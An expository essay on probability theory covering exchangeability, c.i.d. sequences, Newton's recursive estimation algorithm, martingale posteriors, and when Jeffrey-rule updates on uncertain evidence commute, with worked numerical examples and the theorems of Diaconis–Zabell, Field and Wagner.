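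Plausible rules can easily have the same defect. *Asymptotics of predictive distributions driven by sample means and variances* (Garelli, Leisen and colleagues, 2024) studies a rule that predicts each new number from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the numbers so far. The rule uses mean 0 and variance 1 for the first number, and keeps the variance at 1 for the second. The order of past numbers doesn't affect the prediction. But the first number has variance 1, and the second, which is the first plus independent noise, has variance 2, so the two aren't exchangeable.

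Draws from an urn can also fail to be exchangeable. Start with one red ball and one white, and after each draw return the ball with extra balls of its colour, one for red and two for white. The probabilities for the next draw depend only on how many of each colour have come out, but red then white has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, while white then red has probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. According to *Some developments of exchangeable measure-valued Pólya sequences* (Chorbadzhiyska, Sariev and Savov, 2025), an urn's draws are exchangeable only if every draw adds the same total number of balls, apart from colours that leave the urn unchanged, and no draw removes any.

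### Predictions that stay put on average

Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2022), in *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning*, consider the two conditions hard to check in real problems. They recommend a weaker requirement that is much easier to meet, that the sequence be *conditionally identically distributed* (c.i.d.). This means that, given the data so far, every future item has the same distribution, so the forecast for tomorrow is also the forecast for any later day. Equivalently, the predictions form a *martingale*, meaning that the next item may move the forecast up or down, but the expected change is zero.

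The Markov chain isn't c.i.d., because after 0101 the chance of rain is 1/3 on the fifth day and 2/3 on the sixth. Every exchangeable sequence is c.i.d., but some c.i.d. sequences aren't exchangeable. Berti and colleagues give the example of exponential smoothing, a common forecasting method that gives recent items more weight. In one version for binary data, the first forecast is 1/2, and each later forecast is halfway between the previous forecast and the latest value. The forecast goes from 1/2 to 1/4 to 5/8 after 0 then 1, but from 1/2 to 3/4 to 3/8 after 1 then 0.

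So the forecast depends on the order of past outcomes, but swapping the next two outcomes doesn't change their joint probability. If the current forecast is p, "1 then 0" has probability p × (1−p)/2 and "0 then 1" has probability (1−p) × p/2, which are equal. The forecast also stays at p on average, as the c.i.d. property requires.

This sequence is not *stationary*, because the probability of a block of values depends on where the block occurs. Under exponential smoothing, "0 then 1" has probability 1/8 in positions one and two but 3/32 in positions two and three. Olav Kallenberg showed in 1988 that a sequence is exchangeable if and only if it is both stationary and c.i.d. So anyone who uses a c.i.d. rule that isn't exchangeable assumes that the process changes over time, even though the distribution of each single item, judged in advance, stays the same.

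### Algorithms that are exchangeable only in the limit

Berti and colleagues accept that change partly because it fades. Any c.i.d. sequence is *asymptotically exchangeable*, meaning that the distribution of the items from position n onwards approaches an exchangeable one as n grows. This property has attracted statisticians who want fast methods for streaming data.

The best-known case is Newton's algorithm, which Michael Newton and collaborators developed from a 1978 procedure by Smith and Makov, as *Newton's Algorithm as a Gradient Flow* (2026) recounts. It estimates how a hidden quantity varies across a population when each observation is only a noisy reading of one member. Suppose that every patient in a clinic has type A or type B of an illness, and that a test reads "high" for 80 per cent of type A patients and 20 per cent of type B. The aim is to estimate the proportion of type A.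 For each patient, the algorithm takes the current estimate as a prior, conditions on the test result, and moves part of the way from the old estimate to the resulting posterior:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × posterior.

The weight w shrinks as patients arrive. Suppose the starting estimate is 50 per cent and the first two weights are 1/2 and 1/3. A "high" reading gives the first patient an 80 per cent chance of being type A, so the estimate moves to 65 per cent. If the second reading is "low", the second patient has a 32 per cent chance of being type A, and the estimate moves to 54 per cent. If the readings come in the opposite order, the estimate ends at 46 per cent.

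An exact Bayesian analysis gives 50 per cent in both orders. With the matching Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior on the proportion, the estimate after the first reading is again 65 per cent, and the second patient's probability is again 32 per cent. But the "low" reading is also some evidence that type A is less common than it seemed, so the Bayesian lowers the first patient's probability from 80 to 68 per cent. The final estimate is the average of the starting guess and the two patients' probabilities, (50 + 68 + 32)/3 = 50. Newton's algorithm leaves the first patient at 80 and gets (50 + 80 + 32)/3 = 54.

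Fortini and Petrone (2019), in *Quasi-Bayes properties of a procedure for sequential learning in mixture models*, explain that the algorithm gains speed but loses information by not revising earlier inferences. On a grid of m possible values, it processes n observations in a number of steps proportional to m × n.

It is debatable whether the result is still Bayesian. *Stochastic Approximation and Newton's Estimate of a Mixing Distribution* (2011) concludes that the estimate isn't a posterior quantity, because it depends on the order of the data and not just on the sorted values. This is correct for any model with exchangeable data. In their 2019 paper, however, Fortini and Petrone treat the algorithm's estimates as predictions and find that they imply a conditionally identically distributed (c.i.d.) joint distribution for the data. Under this distribution, each estimate is the conditional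 expectation of the estimates' limit.

The algorithm therefore belongs to a Bayesian model in which the population drifts and then settles down. Fortini and Petrone suggest that this model could suit a process that competition or selection disturbs at first. If the clinic's patients are a random sample, the model is wrong, and the algorithm only approximates the right one. Fortini and Petrone also simulated the algorithm's implied prior, using 1,000 sequences of 10,000 observations each, and its curve was quite different from that of the prior the algorithm was meant to approximate.

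Fortini and Petrone extend this reading to online gradient descent, a standard way to train a classifier one example at a time. If the step size shrinks as 1/n, then under mild conditions this method also corresponds to a sequence that is exchangeable in the limit. Battiston and Cappello (2025), in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, allow predictions that are only approximately c.i.d., provided that the departures vanish fast enough.

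Asymptotic exchangeability concerns items far in the future, and it doesn't imply that the current estimate is nearly independent of the order of past data. Under the exponential smoothing rule, swapping a final 0 and 1 moves the forecast by 1/4, however long the sequence. The rule can still be asymptotically exchangeable because such changes become rare under it. Its forecasts must converge, and since each new value moves the forecast halfway towards that value, they can converge only if the values eventually become all 0 or all 1. Few people who smooth their data believe this will happen. *Some cautionary tales about Bayesian predictive inference* (2026) lists overestimating the role of asymptotic exchangeability as one of two common misunderstandings. Newton's algorithm is safer in this respect because its weights shrink, so swapping two neighbouring items matters less and less.

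### Living with order-dependence

Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, replace the prior and likelihood with c.i.d. predictions. They argue that a statistician who had seen the whole population would know the parameter, so uncertainty about the parameter is uncertainty about the missing observations. A computer draws an imaginary next observation from the current prediction, updates the prediction, and repeats this many times. The quantity of interest, calculated from the completed data, is one draw from the *martingale posterior*, and many runs give the whole distribution. With predictions from an ordinary Bayesian model, this method reproduces the ordinary posterior. In a test with ten observations from a normal distribution, 1,000 imaginary observations per run came very close to the exact answer.

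With other predictions, Fong and colleagues write, "we must forsake the usual coherence of belief updating and exchangeability". They require the imaginary observations to be c.i.d., so that simulating them adds uncertainty without shifting the estimate on average. The order of the real data can still affect the starting prediction.

The usual remedy is to run the algorithm on several random orderings of the data and average the results. *Consistency of a recursive estimate of mixing distributions* (2009) proposes averaging over the orderings for Newton's algorithm. Twenty observations have more than 10¹⁸ orderings, so in practice people average over a sample of them. Fong and colleagues use about ten orderings for their method, and *Fast Semiparametric Density Regression with Weight-localized Predictive Recursion* (2026) reports stable results with 20 or 30. According to *On nonparametric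 estimation of a mixing density via the predictive recursion algorithm* (2018), the dependence on order is fairly weak in large samples.

Averaging is less suited to streaming data, because the algorithm no longer needs only the current estimate. It has to keep all the data to reshuffle them. Averaging also doesn't restore exchangeability. It makes the predictions symmetric in the past data, but the order of future readings can still matter. In the clinic example, after one "high" reading, the averaged rule gives "high then low" a probability of 21.5 per cent and "low then high" 20.5 per cent, while the exact Bayesian analysis gives both 20.5 per cent.

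*Permutation-based uncertainty quantification about a mixing distribution* (2019) instead uses the spread of the estimates across orderings as a guide to how uncertain the estimate is. But the exact Bayesian estimate is the same for every ordering, even after two patients, when uncertainty is large, so any link between spread and uncertainty must come from the way this particular algorithm works. Fortini and Petrone's 2019 paper derives an approximate posterior from the implied c.i.d. model instead. In that model, the weights govern both how sensitive the estimates are to reordering and how wide the resulting intervals are.

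According to *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (2026), most martingale-posterior methods of this recursive kind avoid order dependence by computing the starting estimate separately and using the recursion only to simulate future data. The paper's own method doesn't need a separate starting estimate, because its posterior mean is the same for every ordering of the data. It builds on recursive least squares, which fits a regression one observation at a time. Each observation adds to running totals, and the final totals are the same in any order.

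## Why does Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence depend on order?

When evidence is uncertain, order can matter even to someone who has an exchangeable model and computes everything exactly. Jeffrey's rule takes a new probability for a proposition as input and sets the proposition's probability to that value. A later update on a related proposition can change it again, so only the last value set is sure to hold at the end.

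### Learning without certainty

Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, describe a radio listener who is about to hear Shakespeare read by either Olivier or Gielgud. The voice makes the listener fairly confident, but not certain, that the reader is Olivier. The listener may have no certain evidence to condition on, because people recognise voices without working through a list of features. Diaconis and Zabell write that insisting on such a list would be "a logician's parody of a complex psychological process".

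The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for these cases in his 1957 doctoral thesis and developed it in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The person chooses a partition E₁, …, Eₘ and gives its cells new probabilities p₁, …, pₘ. The new probability of any proposition A is then

P*(A) = p₁ P(A | E₁) + … + pₘ P(A | Eₘ).

Jeffrey's rule multiplies the probability of every possibility in a cell Eᵢ by the same number, pᵢ / P(Eᵢ). If the listener's probability for Olivier rises from 50 to 80 per cent, every possibility in which Olivier is reading becomes 1.6 times as probable, and every possibility in which Gielgud is reading becomes 0.4 times as probable. Setting one cell's probability to 1 and the rest to 0 gives ordinary conditioning.

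Because the possibilities in a cell share one multiplier, probabilities conditional on the cell stay the same:

P*(A | Eᵢ) = P(A | Eᵢ), for every A and every i.

Philosophers call this condition *rigidity*. The rule assumes nothing else, because anyone who keeps these conditional probabilities fixed must arrive at the formula above. W. A. Whitworth's textbook *Choice and Chance* (1901) already contains the same reasoning. In one example, news about a race raises runner A's chance of winning from 2/11 to 1/2. The chance that A loses therefore falls from 9/11 to 1/2, and Whitworth reduces the chances of B and C in the same ratio, 18 to 11.

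The listener has to judge whether rigidity holds for the evidence at hand. Diaconis and Zabell (1983), in *Some Alternatives to Bayes' Rule*, point out that the sound quality might also be evidence of the recording's date. Then hearing it would change the probability that the recording is early given that Olivier is reading, and the listener couldn't use the rule on the two-cell partition.

Exchangeability sometimes supplies a suitable partition. In another of their examples, someone with exchangeable beliefs about the next three operations at a hospital hears that a different hospital succeeded in 80 operations out of 100. This gives no information about the order of the three coming results, so the person's beliefs should stay exchangeable. That is equivalent to rigidity on the partition by number of successes. For instance, given two successes, the three possible orders remain equally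 likely. The person then only has to choose new probabilities for 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes.

Almost any change in a person's beliefs is a Jeffrey update on some partition. Diaconis and Zabell show that if the old and new beliefs leave the same possibilities open, one can form this partition by grouping together the possibilities whose probabilities changed by the same factor. So the rule constrains a person only once they have an independent reason to use a particular partition.

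### Two updates on the same partition

Suppose one glimpse of a cloth leads someone to set the probability of green at 80 per cent, and a later glimpse leads them to set it at 40. They end at 40. If they set 40 first and 80 afterwards, they end at 80. In general, setting the probability of Eᵢ to pᵢ multiplies the probability of every outcome in Eᵢ by pᵢ / P(Eᵢ), and then setting it to qᵢ multiplies those probabilities by qᵢ / pᵢ. The pᵢ cancels, leaving qᵢ / P(Eᵢ), the same factor the second update would give alone.

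*Learning with Confidence* (2025) classes Jeffrey's rule, along with conditioning, as a full-confidence update. Repeating such an update straight away changes nothing, and nobody can undo it, because it destroys information in the prior. What Jeffrey's rule discards is the old probabilities of the cells, which may rest on a great deal of earlier evidence. Anyone who sets green at 40 per cent therefore has to take the earlier glimpse into account when choosing that number, because the rule won't do it for them. (A rule with Bayes factors as its input would combine the two glimpses instead.)

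### Two related propositions

When the updates concern different propositions, the later update overwrites only part of the earlier one's effect. Let E be "it rained last night" and F be "the lawn is wet". Someone starts with the probabilities in the first column below. One piece of soft evidence leads them to set the probability of E to 0.8, and another leads them to set the probability of F to 0.6.

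| | Start | Rain set to 0.8 | Then wet to 0.6 | Wet set to 0.6 | Then rain to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, wet | 0.30 | 0.600 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.655 |
| Rain, dry | 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.145 |
| No rain, wet | 0.20 | 0.067 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.086 |
| No rain, dry | 0.40 | 0.133 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.114 |
| P(rain) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| P(wet) | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.740 |

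If the person updates on rain first, they end with P(rain) = 0.78 and P(wet) = 0.60. If they update on the lawn first, they end with P(rain) = 0.80 and P(wet) of about 0.74. The results differ because the effect of setting P(wet) to 0.6 depends on its current value. At the start P(wet) is 0.5, so the change is evidence for a wet lawn. Setting P(rain) to 0.8 first raises P(wet) to 0.667, so the change to 0.6 is then evidence against a wet lawn, which makes rain less likely.

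Order makes no difference in a criminal case that Diaconis and Zabell describe. There are four equally likely suspects, a, b, c and d, of whom a and b are left-handed and a and c are women. One piece of evidence makes it 80 per cent likely that the thief is left-handed, and another makes it 70 per cent likely that the thief is a woman. Updating on them in either order gives probabilities of 0.56 for a, 0.24 for b, 0.14 for c and 0.06 for d. Half the left-handed suspects are women and so are half the right-handed ones, so shifting probability towards the left-handed suspects leaves the probability that the thief is a woman at 50 per cent. Likewise, shifting probability towards the women does not change the probability that the thief is left-handed.

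Jeffrey's rule can depend on order even when the data are exchangeable. Suppose someone sees two tosses of the coin from the drawer, which may be fair or biased, in bad light, and sets the probability of heads at 0.9 for toss 1 and 0.2 for toss 2. Updating on toss 1 first leaves the coin 45.5 per cent likely to be biased, while updating on toss 2 first leaves it 46.1 per cent likely. The results differ because tosses of an unfamiliar coin are not independent, so revising the probability of heads on one toss changes the forecast for the other. Liu, Sekatski and Scarani (2026), in *Quantum Belief Characterization*, trace this kind of order-dependence to soft evidence having meaning only relative to what the person currently believes.

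### When two Jeffrey updates commute

Diaconis and Zabell worked out exactly when order makes no difference. Take a partition with cells Eᵢ and targets pᵢ, and another with cells Fⱼ and targets qⱼ. Write P_E for the beliefs after updating on the Eᵢ alone, and P_EF for the beliefs after updating on the Eᵢ and then the Fⱼ. Define P_F and P_FE in the same way. Then

P_EF(Eᵢ and Fⱼ) = P(Eᵢ and Fⱼ) × pᵢ / P(Eᵢ) × qⱼ / P_E(Fⱼ),

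P_FE(Eᵢ and Fⱼ) = P(Eᵢ and Fⱼ) × qⱼ / P(Fⱼ) × pᵢ / P_F(Eᵢ).

Neither order changes the proportions inside a combination "Eᵢ and Fⱼ", so the final beliefs agree everywhere if they agree on these combinations.

**If both orders meet both sets of targets, the final beliefs are the same.** Diaconis and Zabell derive this from a 1975 theorem by Imre Csiszár, but for finite partitions there is a short direct proof. By the two formulas, the ratio P_EF / P_FE for a combination is a number that depends only on i times a number that depends only on j. Its logarithm is therefore a row number plus a column number. Now add up, over all combinations with positive final probability,

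(P_EF − P_FE) × log(P_EF / P_FE).

If both orders meet all the targets, P_EF and P_FE have the same row totals and the same column totals, so the sum is zero. No term is negative, because the logarithm and the difference always have the same sign. Every term is therefore zero, so P_EF and P_FE are equal. Conversely, if P_EF and P_FE are equal, they meet all the targets, because each meets the targets of its last update.

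The order of two updates doesn't matter only if both targets hold whichever update comes first. Suppose the person with the wet lawn sets the probability of rain to 0.8 and the probability that the lawn is wet to 2/3. If they update on rain first, the probability of a wet lawn is already 2/3, so the second update changes nothing and both targets hold. If they update on the lawn first, the rain update then moves the probability of a wet lawn to about 0.79, so the lawn target no longer holds.

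**The updates commute exactly when the partitions are Jeffrey independent.** Diaconis and Zabell call the partitions *Jeffrey independent*, for given targets, if updating on the Eᵢ leaves every P(Fⱼ) unchanged and updating on the Fⱼ leaves every P(Eᵢ) unchanged. When that holds, P_E(Fⱼ) = P(Fⱼ) and P_F(Eᵢ) = P(Eᵢ), so the two formulas are identical. For the other direction, set the formulas equal and cancel what they share:

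P_E(Fⱼ) / P(Fⱼ) = P_F(Eᵢ) / P(Eᵢ).

The left side depends only on j and the right side only on i, so both equal some constant c. Summing P_E(Fⱼ) = c × P(Fⱼ) over j gives c = 1, so Jeffrey independence holds.

The cancelling requires every combination and every target to have positive probability. Diaconis and Zabell don't state this restriction, but the theorem is false without it. For example, setting the probabilities of rain and a wet lawn to 1 is ordinary conditioning, which always commutes. But the two updates are not Jeffrey independent, because setting rain to 1 moves the probability of a wet lawn from 0.5 to 0.75. They still commute because Jeffrey's rule only multiplies probabilities, so a possibility that reaches zero stays there and no later update can change a probability that has been set to 1. Two updates on the same partition with the same targets also commute without Jeffrey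 independence, because the second update changes nothing.

Jeffrey updates on the Eᵢ and the Fⱼ commute for all targets exactly when the Eᵢ and Fⱼ are independent in the ordinary sense. If they are independent, P_E(Fⱼ) is an average of the P(Fⱼ | Eᵢ), all of which equal P(Fⱼ), so it equals P(Fⱼ) whatever the targets are. If they are dependent, some P(Fⱼ | Eᵢ) differs from P(Fⱼ), and a target that puts nearly all the probability on that Eᵢ makes P_E(Fⱼ) close to P(Fⱼ | Eᵢ).

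Between these extremes, dependent partitions can commute for some targets and not others, but only if they have enough cells. When each partition has two cells, as with rain and the lawn, changing the probability of E changes the probability of F unless the two are independent. So if all four combinations are possible and the targets lie strictly between 0 and 1, updates on two dependent propositions commute only if neither update changes anything.

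When each partition has three cells, the effects of an update on the other partition can cancel. Suppose a parcel is equally likely to come from Leeds, York or Hull. Carriers A, B and C handle Leeds parcels in the ratio 3:1:2, York parcels in the ratio 1:3:2, and Hull parcels equally. Evidence that puts Hull at 0.6 and Leeds and York at 0.2 each leaves every carrier at 1/3, because Leeds parcels favour A as much as York parcels favour B. Evidence about the carriers that gives A and B equal probability also leaves the towns unchanged, so the two updates commute. Evidence that favoured Leeds over York would make A more likely than B, and the effects would no longer cancel.

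### Imposing both targets at once

If successive updates fail to meet both targets, the person can look for beliefs that meet them together. Many probability functions will usually do, so the person needs a way to choose. A common choice is the one closest to the old beliefs in KL divergence, which for a new distribution Q and an old one P is

KL(Q, P) = Σ Q(w) log(Q(w) / P(w)),

summed over the possibilities w.

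For a single partition, minimising the divergence gives Jeffrey's rule. The divergence splits into a part that compares the cell probabilities and a part that compares the probabilities within each cell. The targets fix the first part, and the second is smallest, at zero, when the probabilities within each cell keep their old proportions. Minimising the divergence therefore implies rigidity. Diaconis and Zabell show that Jeffrey's rule also minimises two other standard distances, though other distributions can also minimise one of them, the variation distance.

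For two partitions, applying Jeffrey's rule repeatedly gives the answer. The person sets rain at 0.8, then the lawn at 0.6, then rain at 0.8 again, and so on. After successive updates on the lawn, the probability of rain is 0.78, 0.798 and about 0.7998, converging to 0.8. Statisticians call this *iterated proportional fitting* and use it to adjust tables of counts to known totals. *Towards a universal representation of statistical dependence* (2023) lists a 1940 paper by Deming and Stephan as the method's earliest source.

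Each step multiplies a whole row or column of the table by one number, which leaves the odds ratio unchanged:

P(rain, wet) × P(no rain, dry) / [P(rain, dry) × P(no rain, wet)] = (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.2) = 6.

Only one table has an odds ratio of 6, rain at 0.8 and the lawn at 0.6. Its entries, in the order of the table above, are about 0.547, 0.253, 0.053 and 0.147. The process reaches this table whichever update comes first, so *Categorical Distributions of Maximum Entropy under Marginal Constraints* (2022) fixes an arbitrary order for the constraints and cycles through them until all of them hold. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (Munk, Mead and Wood, 2022) describes a method that Valtorta and colleagues built on the same principle for Bayesian networks, which are large models of many linked variables.

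The remedy requires the person to remember every earlier target, because their current beliefs don't show which probabilities they mean to protect. They must also want to keep those targets. Someone who sets the probability of rain at 0.8 and then finds the lawn drier than expected might think that rain has become less likely, but imposing both targets rules out that inference.

Some pairs of targets are also impossible to meet together. If rain always made the lawn wet, nobody could coherently hold rain at 0.8 and a wet lawn at 0.6, since "rain" and "dry lawn" would exclude each other but have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to 1.2. For countable partitions, Diaconis and Zabell show that coherent beliefs meeting both sets of targets exist unless some group of Eᵢ and some group of Fⱼ exclude each other and have targets that sum to more than 1.

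The result also depends on the choice of distance. In Diaconis and Zabell's example, the four combinations of E and F being true or false start with probability 1/4 each, and the new probabilities of E and F must both be 1/3. Minimising KL divergence keeps E and F independent, so "E and F" gets probability 1/9. Minimising the variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the four probabilities, gives 1/12. They urge considerable caution about claims that minimising KL divergence is the only correct method.

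*Updating Probabilities* (2014) compares the KL answer with conditioning in a richer model that also describes what the person might have observed. The two almost never agree unless the problem reduces to Jeffrey's rule. Targets of 0.8 for rain and 2/3 for the lawn do reduce to it, because setting rain to 0.8 also brings the lawn to 2/3, but targets of 0.8 and 0.6 don't.

### Adding instead of multiplying

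A different distance leads to a different rule even for one partition. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, start from the idea that beliefs should be as close to the truth as possible. They measure the inaccuracy of a belief by its squared distance from the truth, where the true possibility has the value 1 and the others 0. Among the beliefs that meet the targets, a person should adopt those with the least expected inaccuracy, calculated from their current beliefs. These are the beliefs nearest to the current ones in Euclidean distance.

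Where Jeffrey's rule multiplies every possibility in a cell by the same number, this rule adds the same number to each. If that would make a probability negative, the rule sets it to zero and recalculates the amount for the rest of the cell. In their example, a distant figure is Paul, a blond man, with probability 1/3, Jeff, a black-haired man, with probability 1/2, or Taj, a black-haired woman, with probability 1/6. An experience then sets "the person is male" at 1/2. Jeffrey's rule gives Paul 1/5 and Jeff 3/10, keeping their ratio. The additive rule takes 1/6 from each, giving 1/6 and 1/3. Its expected inaccuracy is 7/9, against 39/50 for Jeffrey's rule, so the gain is tiny. (The paper prints 35/54 for the additive rule, which is an arithmetical slip.)

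Adding equal amounts can make far-fetched possibilities oddly probable. Suppose a cell contains an ordinary explanation with probability 0.2 and a bizarre one with probability 0.001, and the evidence raises the cell's probability to 0.6. The additive rule raises the bizarre explanation's probability to about 0.2. Levinstein argues in *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating* that the rule is irrational, and that this is a reason to reject squared error as a measure of inaccuracy.

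The additive rule doesn't commute in general either. Leitgeb and Pettigrew add a second target, black hair at 3/4. Only one set of beliefs meets both targets, with Paul and Jeff at 1/4 each and Taj at 1/2, and neither order reaches it:

| | Paul | Jeff | Taj | P(male) | P(black hair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male to 1/2, then black hair to 3/4 | 1/4 | 7/24 | 11/24 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Black hair to 3/4, then male to 1/2 | 5/48 | 19/48 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

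For the rain and the lawn, however, the additive rule commutes. Setting rain at 0.8 adds 0.2 to each of the two rain possibilities and takes 0.2 from each of the others. One possibility in each pair has a wet lawn, so the probability of a wet lawn doesn't change. Both orders give the four possibilities probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.15, which meet both targets.

The additive rule therefore depends on how many possibilities the person distinguishes, not on how probable they are. If the person splits "rain, wet" into two equally likely cases, say according to whether a neighbour was awake, the rain cell contains two wet possibilities and one dry one. Setting the probability of rain to 0.8 then makes a wet lawn more likely, and the updates no longer commute. Jeffrey's rule gives the same answers however finely the person divides the combinations.

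Even without the split, the agreement depends on no probability reaching zero. If the target for rain is 0.9 instead of 0.8, both orders still meet both targets, but the probability of "rain, wet" is 0.575 if rain comes first and 0.6 if the lawn comes first. Under Jeffrey's rule, two orders that both meet both targets are guaranteed to agree, but under this rule they aren't.

The additive rule can raise a probability from zero, so a later update can undo an earlier certainty. If the person sets rain at 1 and then a wet lawn at 1, the probability of "no rain, wet" rises from 0 to 0.2, and the probability of rain falls to 0.8. In the opposite order, the probability of a wet lawn falls from 1 to 0.775. Leitgeb and Pettigrew don't use the additive rule for propositions that someone learns for certain. They take such evidence to remove possibilities from consideration altogether, and minimising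 expected inaccuracy over those that remain gives ordinary conditioning.

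## What must be held fixed for Jeffrey updates to commute?

In the rain example, the same target for the lawn was evidence for a wet lawn in one order and against it in the other, so a target doesn't identify what a person has learned. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap made this point in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s, according to Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"* (2022). A person's new probability reflects all their evidence, so it doesn't measure what the new evidence contributed.

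### A multiplier on the odds

Hartry Field proposed such a measure in *A Note on Jeffrey Conditionalization* (1978). In Field's version, an experience supplies a positive number β instead of a target. The person multiplies the odds of E by β, which gives

P′(E) = β P(E) / [β P(E) + P(not E)],

and then changes everything else by Jeffrey's rule. The number β is the Bayes factor of the update. (Field wrote it on a logarithmic scale, which makes no difference here.) The same β can move probabilities by very different amounts. In an example from Schwarz, a Bayes factor of 3 takes a probability of 0.25 to 0.5, but it takes 0.01 only to about 0.03, and 0.9 to about 0.96.

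To prove that these updates commute, allow any number of cells. One update gives each cell Eᵢ a positive multiplier uᵢ, and the other gives each cell Fⱼ a positive multiplier vⱼ. In each update, the person multiplies the probability of every possibility by its cell's multiplier, then divides everything by the new total. After both updates, a possibility w that lies in Eᵢ and Fⱼ has a probability proportional to

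uᵢ × vⱼ × P(w).

The divisions scale every possibility equally, so they don't change the proportions. Swapping the updates only swaps two factors in the product, so both orders give the same proportions and therefore the same probabilities. Multiplying every uᵢ by the same positive number would also change nothing, so only the ratios between multipliers matter. The ratio uᵢ / uₖ is the Bayes factor for Eᵢ against Eₖ.

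Suppose one piece of evidence multiplies the odds of rain by 4 and another multiplies the odds of a wet lawn by 3/2. The four possibilities (rain and wet, rain and dry, no rain and wet, no rain and dry) start in the proportions 3 : 1 : 2 : 4. If we update on rain first, multiplying the rain possibilities by 4 gives 12 : 4 : 2 : 4, and multiplying the wet possibilities by 3 and the dry ones by 2 then gives 36 : 8 : 6 : 8. If we update on the lawn first, we get 9 : 2 : 6 : 8, and updating on rain then gives the same 36 : 8 : 6 : 8. The final probabilities are 18/29, 4/29, 3/29 and 4/29 in either order.

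### Why ratios of probabilities don't work

In 1988 Jeffrey tried to simplify Field's method by using the *relevance quotient*, Carnap's name for the new probability of a proposition divided by its old one. With the targets from the rain example, raising the probability of rain to 0.8 gives quotients of 2 for rain and 1/3 for no rain. Then lowering the probability of a wet lawn from 0.667 to 0.6 gives quotients of 0.9 for wet and 1.2 for dry. Since multiplication commutes, Jeffrey expected the same quotients to work in the opposite order.

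The final beliefs are the same, but the intermediate ones are incoherent. The probabilities of a wet lawn and a dry lawn both start at 0.5, so applying the lawn's quotients first gives 0.45 and 0.6, which add up to 1.05. Jeffrey's own example has the same fault, with probabilities that sum to 441/437. A relevance quotient implicitly limits the old probability, because a probability above 1/2 cannot be doubled. Odds have no such limit, because any positive multiple of a person's odds is also a possible value.

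Jeffrey's remedy was to divide by the total after each step. In the rain example, dividing by 1.05 brings the probability of a wet lawn to 3/7. The rain quotients then give a total of 1/1.05, and dividing by that produces the same final beliefs as before. But the quotients now depend on the order. The lawn's are 0.9 and 1.2 when it comes second, and about 0.86 and 1.14 when it comes first. Their ratio, which is the Bayes factor for a wet lawn, is 3/4 in both orders.

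Jeffrey discussed the problem with Wagner in the late 1990s but never published the correction, so Wagner did. Wagner finds it ironic that a paper Jeffrey wrote with Michael Hendrickson around the time of the error already expressed Jeffrey's rule in terms of Bayes factors.

### Wagner's theorems

Field's result leaves open whether some quantity other than the Bayes factor could be held fixed to make Jeffrey updates commute. Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, showed that, apart from some special cases, none could. Suppose two people start with the same beliefs, and one makes a Jeffrey update on the Eᵢ and then one on the Fⱼ, while the other makes the updates in the opposite order. Outside those special cases, they end up with the same beliefs only if the Bayes factors for each update are the same in both orders.

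If the Bayes factors for the Eᵢ and the Fⱼ are the same in both orders, the two people end with the same beliefs. This follows from the product above.

**If the two people end with the same beliefs, and every combination of an Eᵢ and an Fⱼ has positive probability, the Bayes factors are the same in both orders.** A version of the proof in Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Jeffrey Pooling* shows why. Consider only the possibilities in which the lawn is wet. The update on the lawn multiplies all of these by the same number, so it can't change the odds of rain among them. Only the update on rain can. In either order, then, the Bayes factor for rain is

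[final P(rain, wet) / final P(no rain, wet)] ÷ [initial P(rain, wet) / initial P(no rain, wet)].

If the final beliefs agree, this number is the same for both people. Applying the same argument to only the possibilities in which it rained gives the Bayes factor for the lawn.

The proof needs only one lawn cell that is compatible with both rain and no rain, and one rain cell that is compatible with both a wet and a dry lawn, so Wagner's condition is weaker than requiring every combination to be possible. For example, the theorem would still apply if rain always made the lawn wet.

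The Jeffrey updates in the rain example failed to commute because the same target probabilities gave different Bayes factors in each order. Updating on rain first gave factors of 6 for rain and 3/4 for a wet lawn, while updating on the lawn first gave about 5.1 and 3/2. Wagner notes that, for fixed targets, the Bayes factors agree exactly when the partitions are Jeffrey independent. This theorem and the one from Diaconis and Zabell therefore identify the same cases.

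### The same glance twice

The theorems don't specify what determines a Bayes factor. Field took β to express the direct effect of a sensory stimulus, whatever the person already believed. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that repeating one uncertain experience would then push belief towards certainty. Suppose a glance at a tablecloth in a dim room raises the probability that it is green from 0.2 to 0.4, a Bayes factor of 8/3. A second, identical glance would raise it to 0.64, a third to 0.83 and a tenth to over 99.9 per cent, but nobody becomes sure of a cloth's colour by looking at it repeatedly in bad light.

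Wagner replied that "we learn nothing new from repeated glances", so every glance after the first has a Bayes factor of one. Someone who could condition on the glances would reach much the same answer, because after the first glance, the second is almost certain to look the same whatever the colour of the cloth, and so is hardly evidence. The theorems still hold on this view, since they apply to Bayes factors from any source, but Wagner has to give up Field's idea that the experience alone determines the Bayes factor.

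The person's current beliefs may not determine it either, as the blog post *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* argues. Someone who is 40 per cent confident that the cloth is green may have got there through an identical glance, through some quite different experience, or without looking at all. The second glance should count for little only in the first case, but the figure of 40 per cent is the same in all three. So to choose the multiplier, the person needs some record of earlier experiences as well as their present probabilities.

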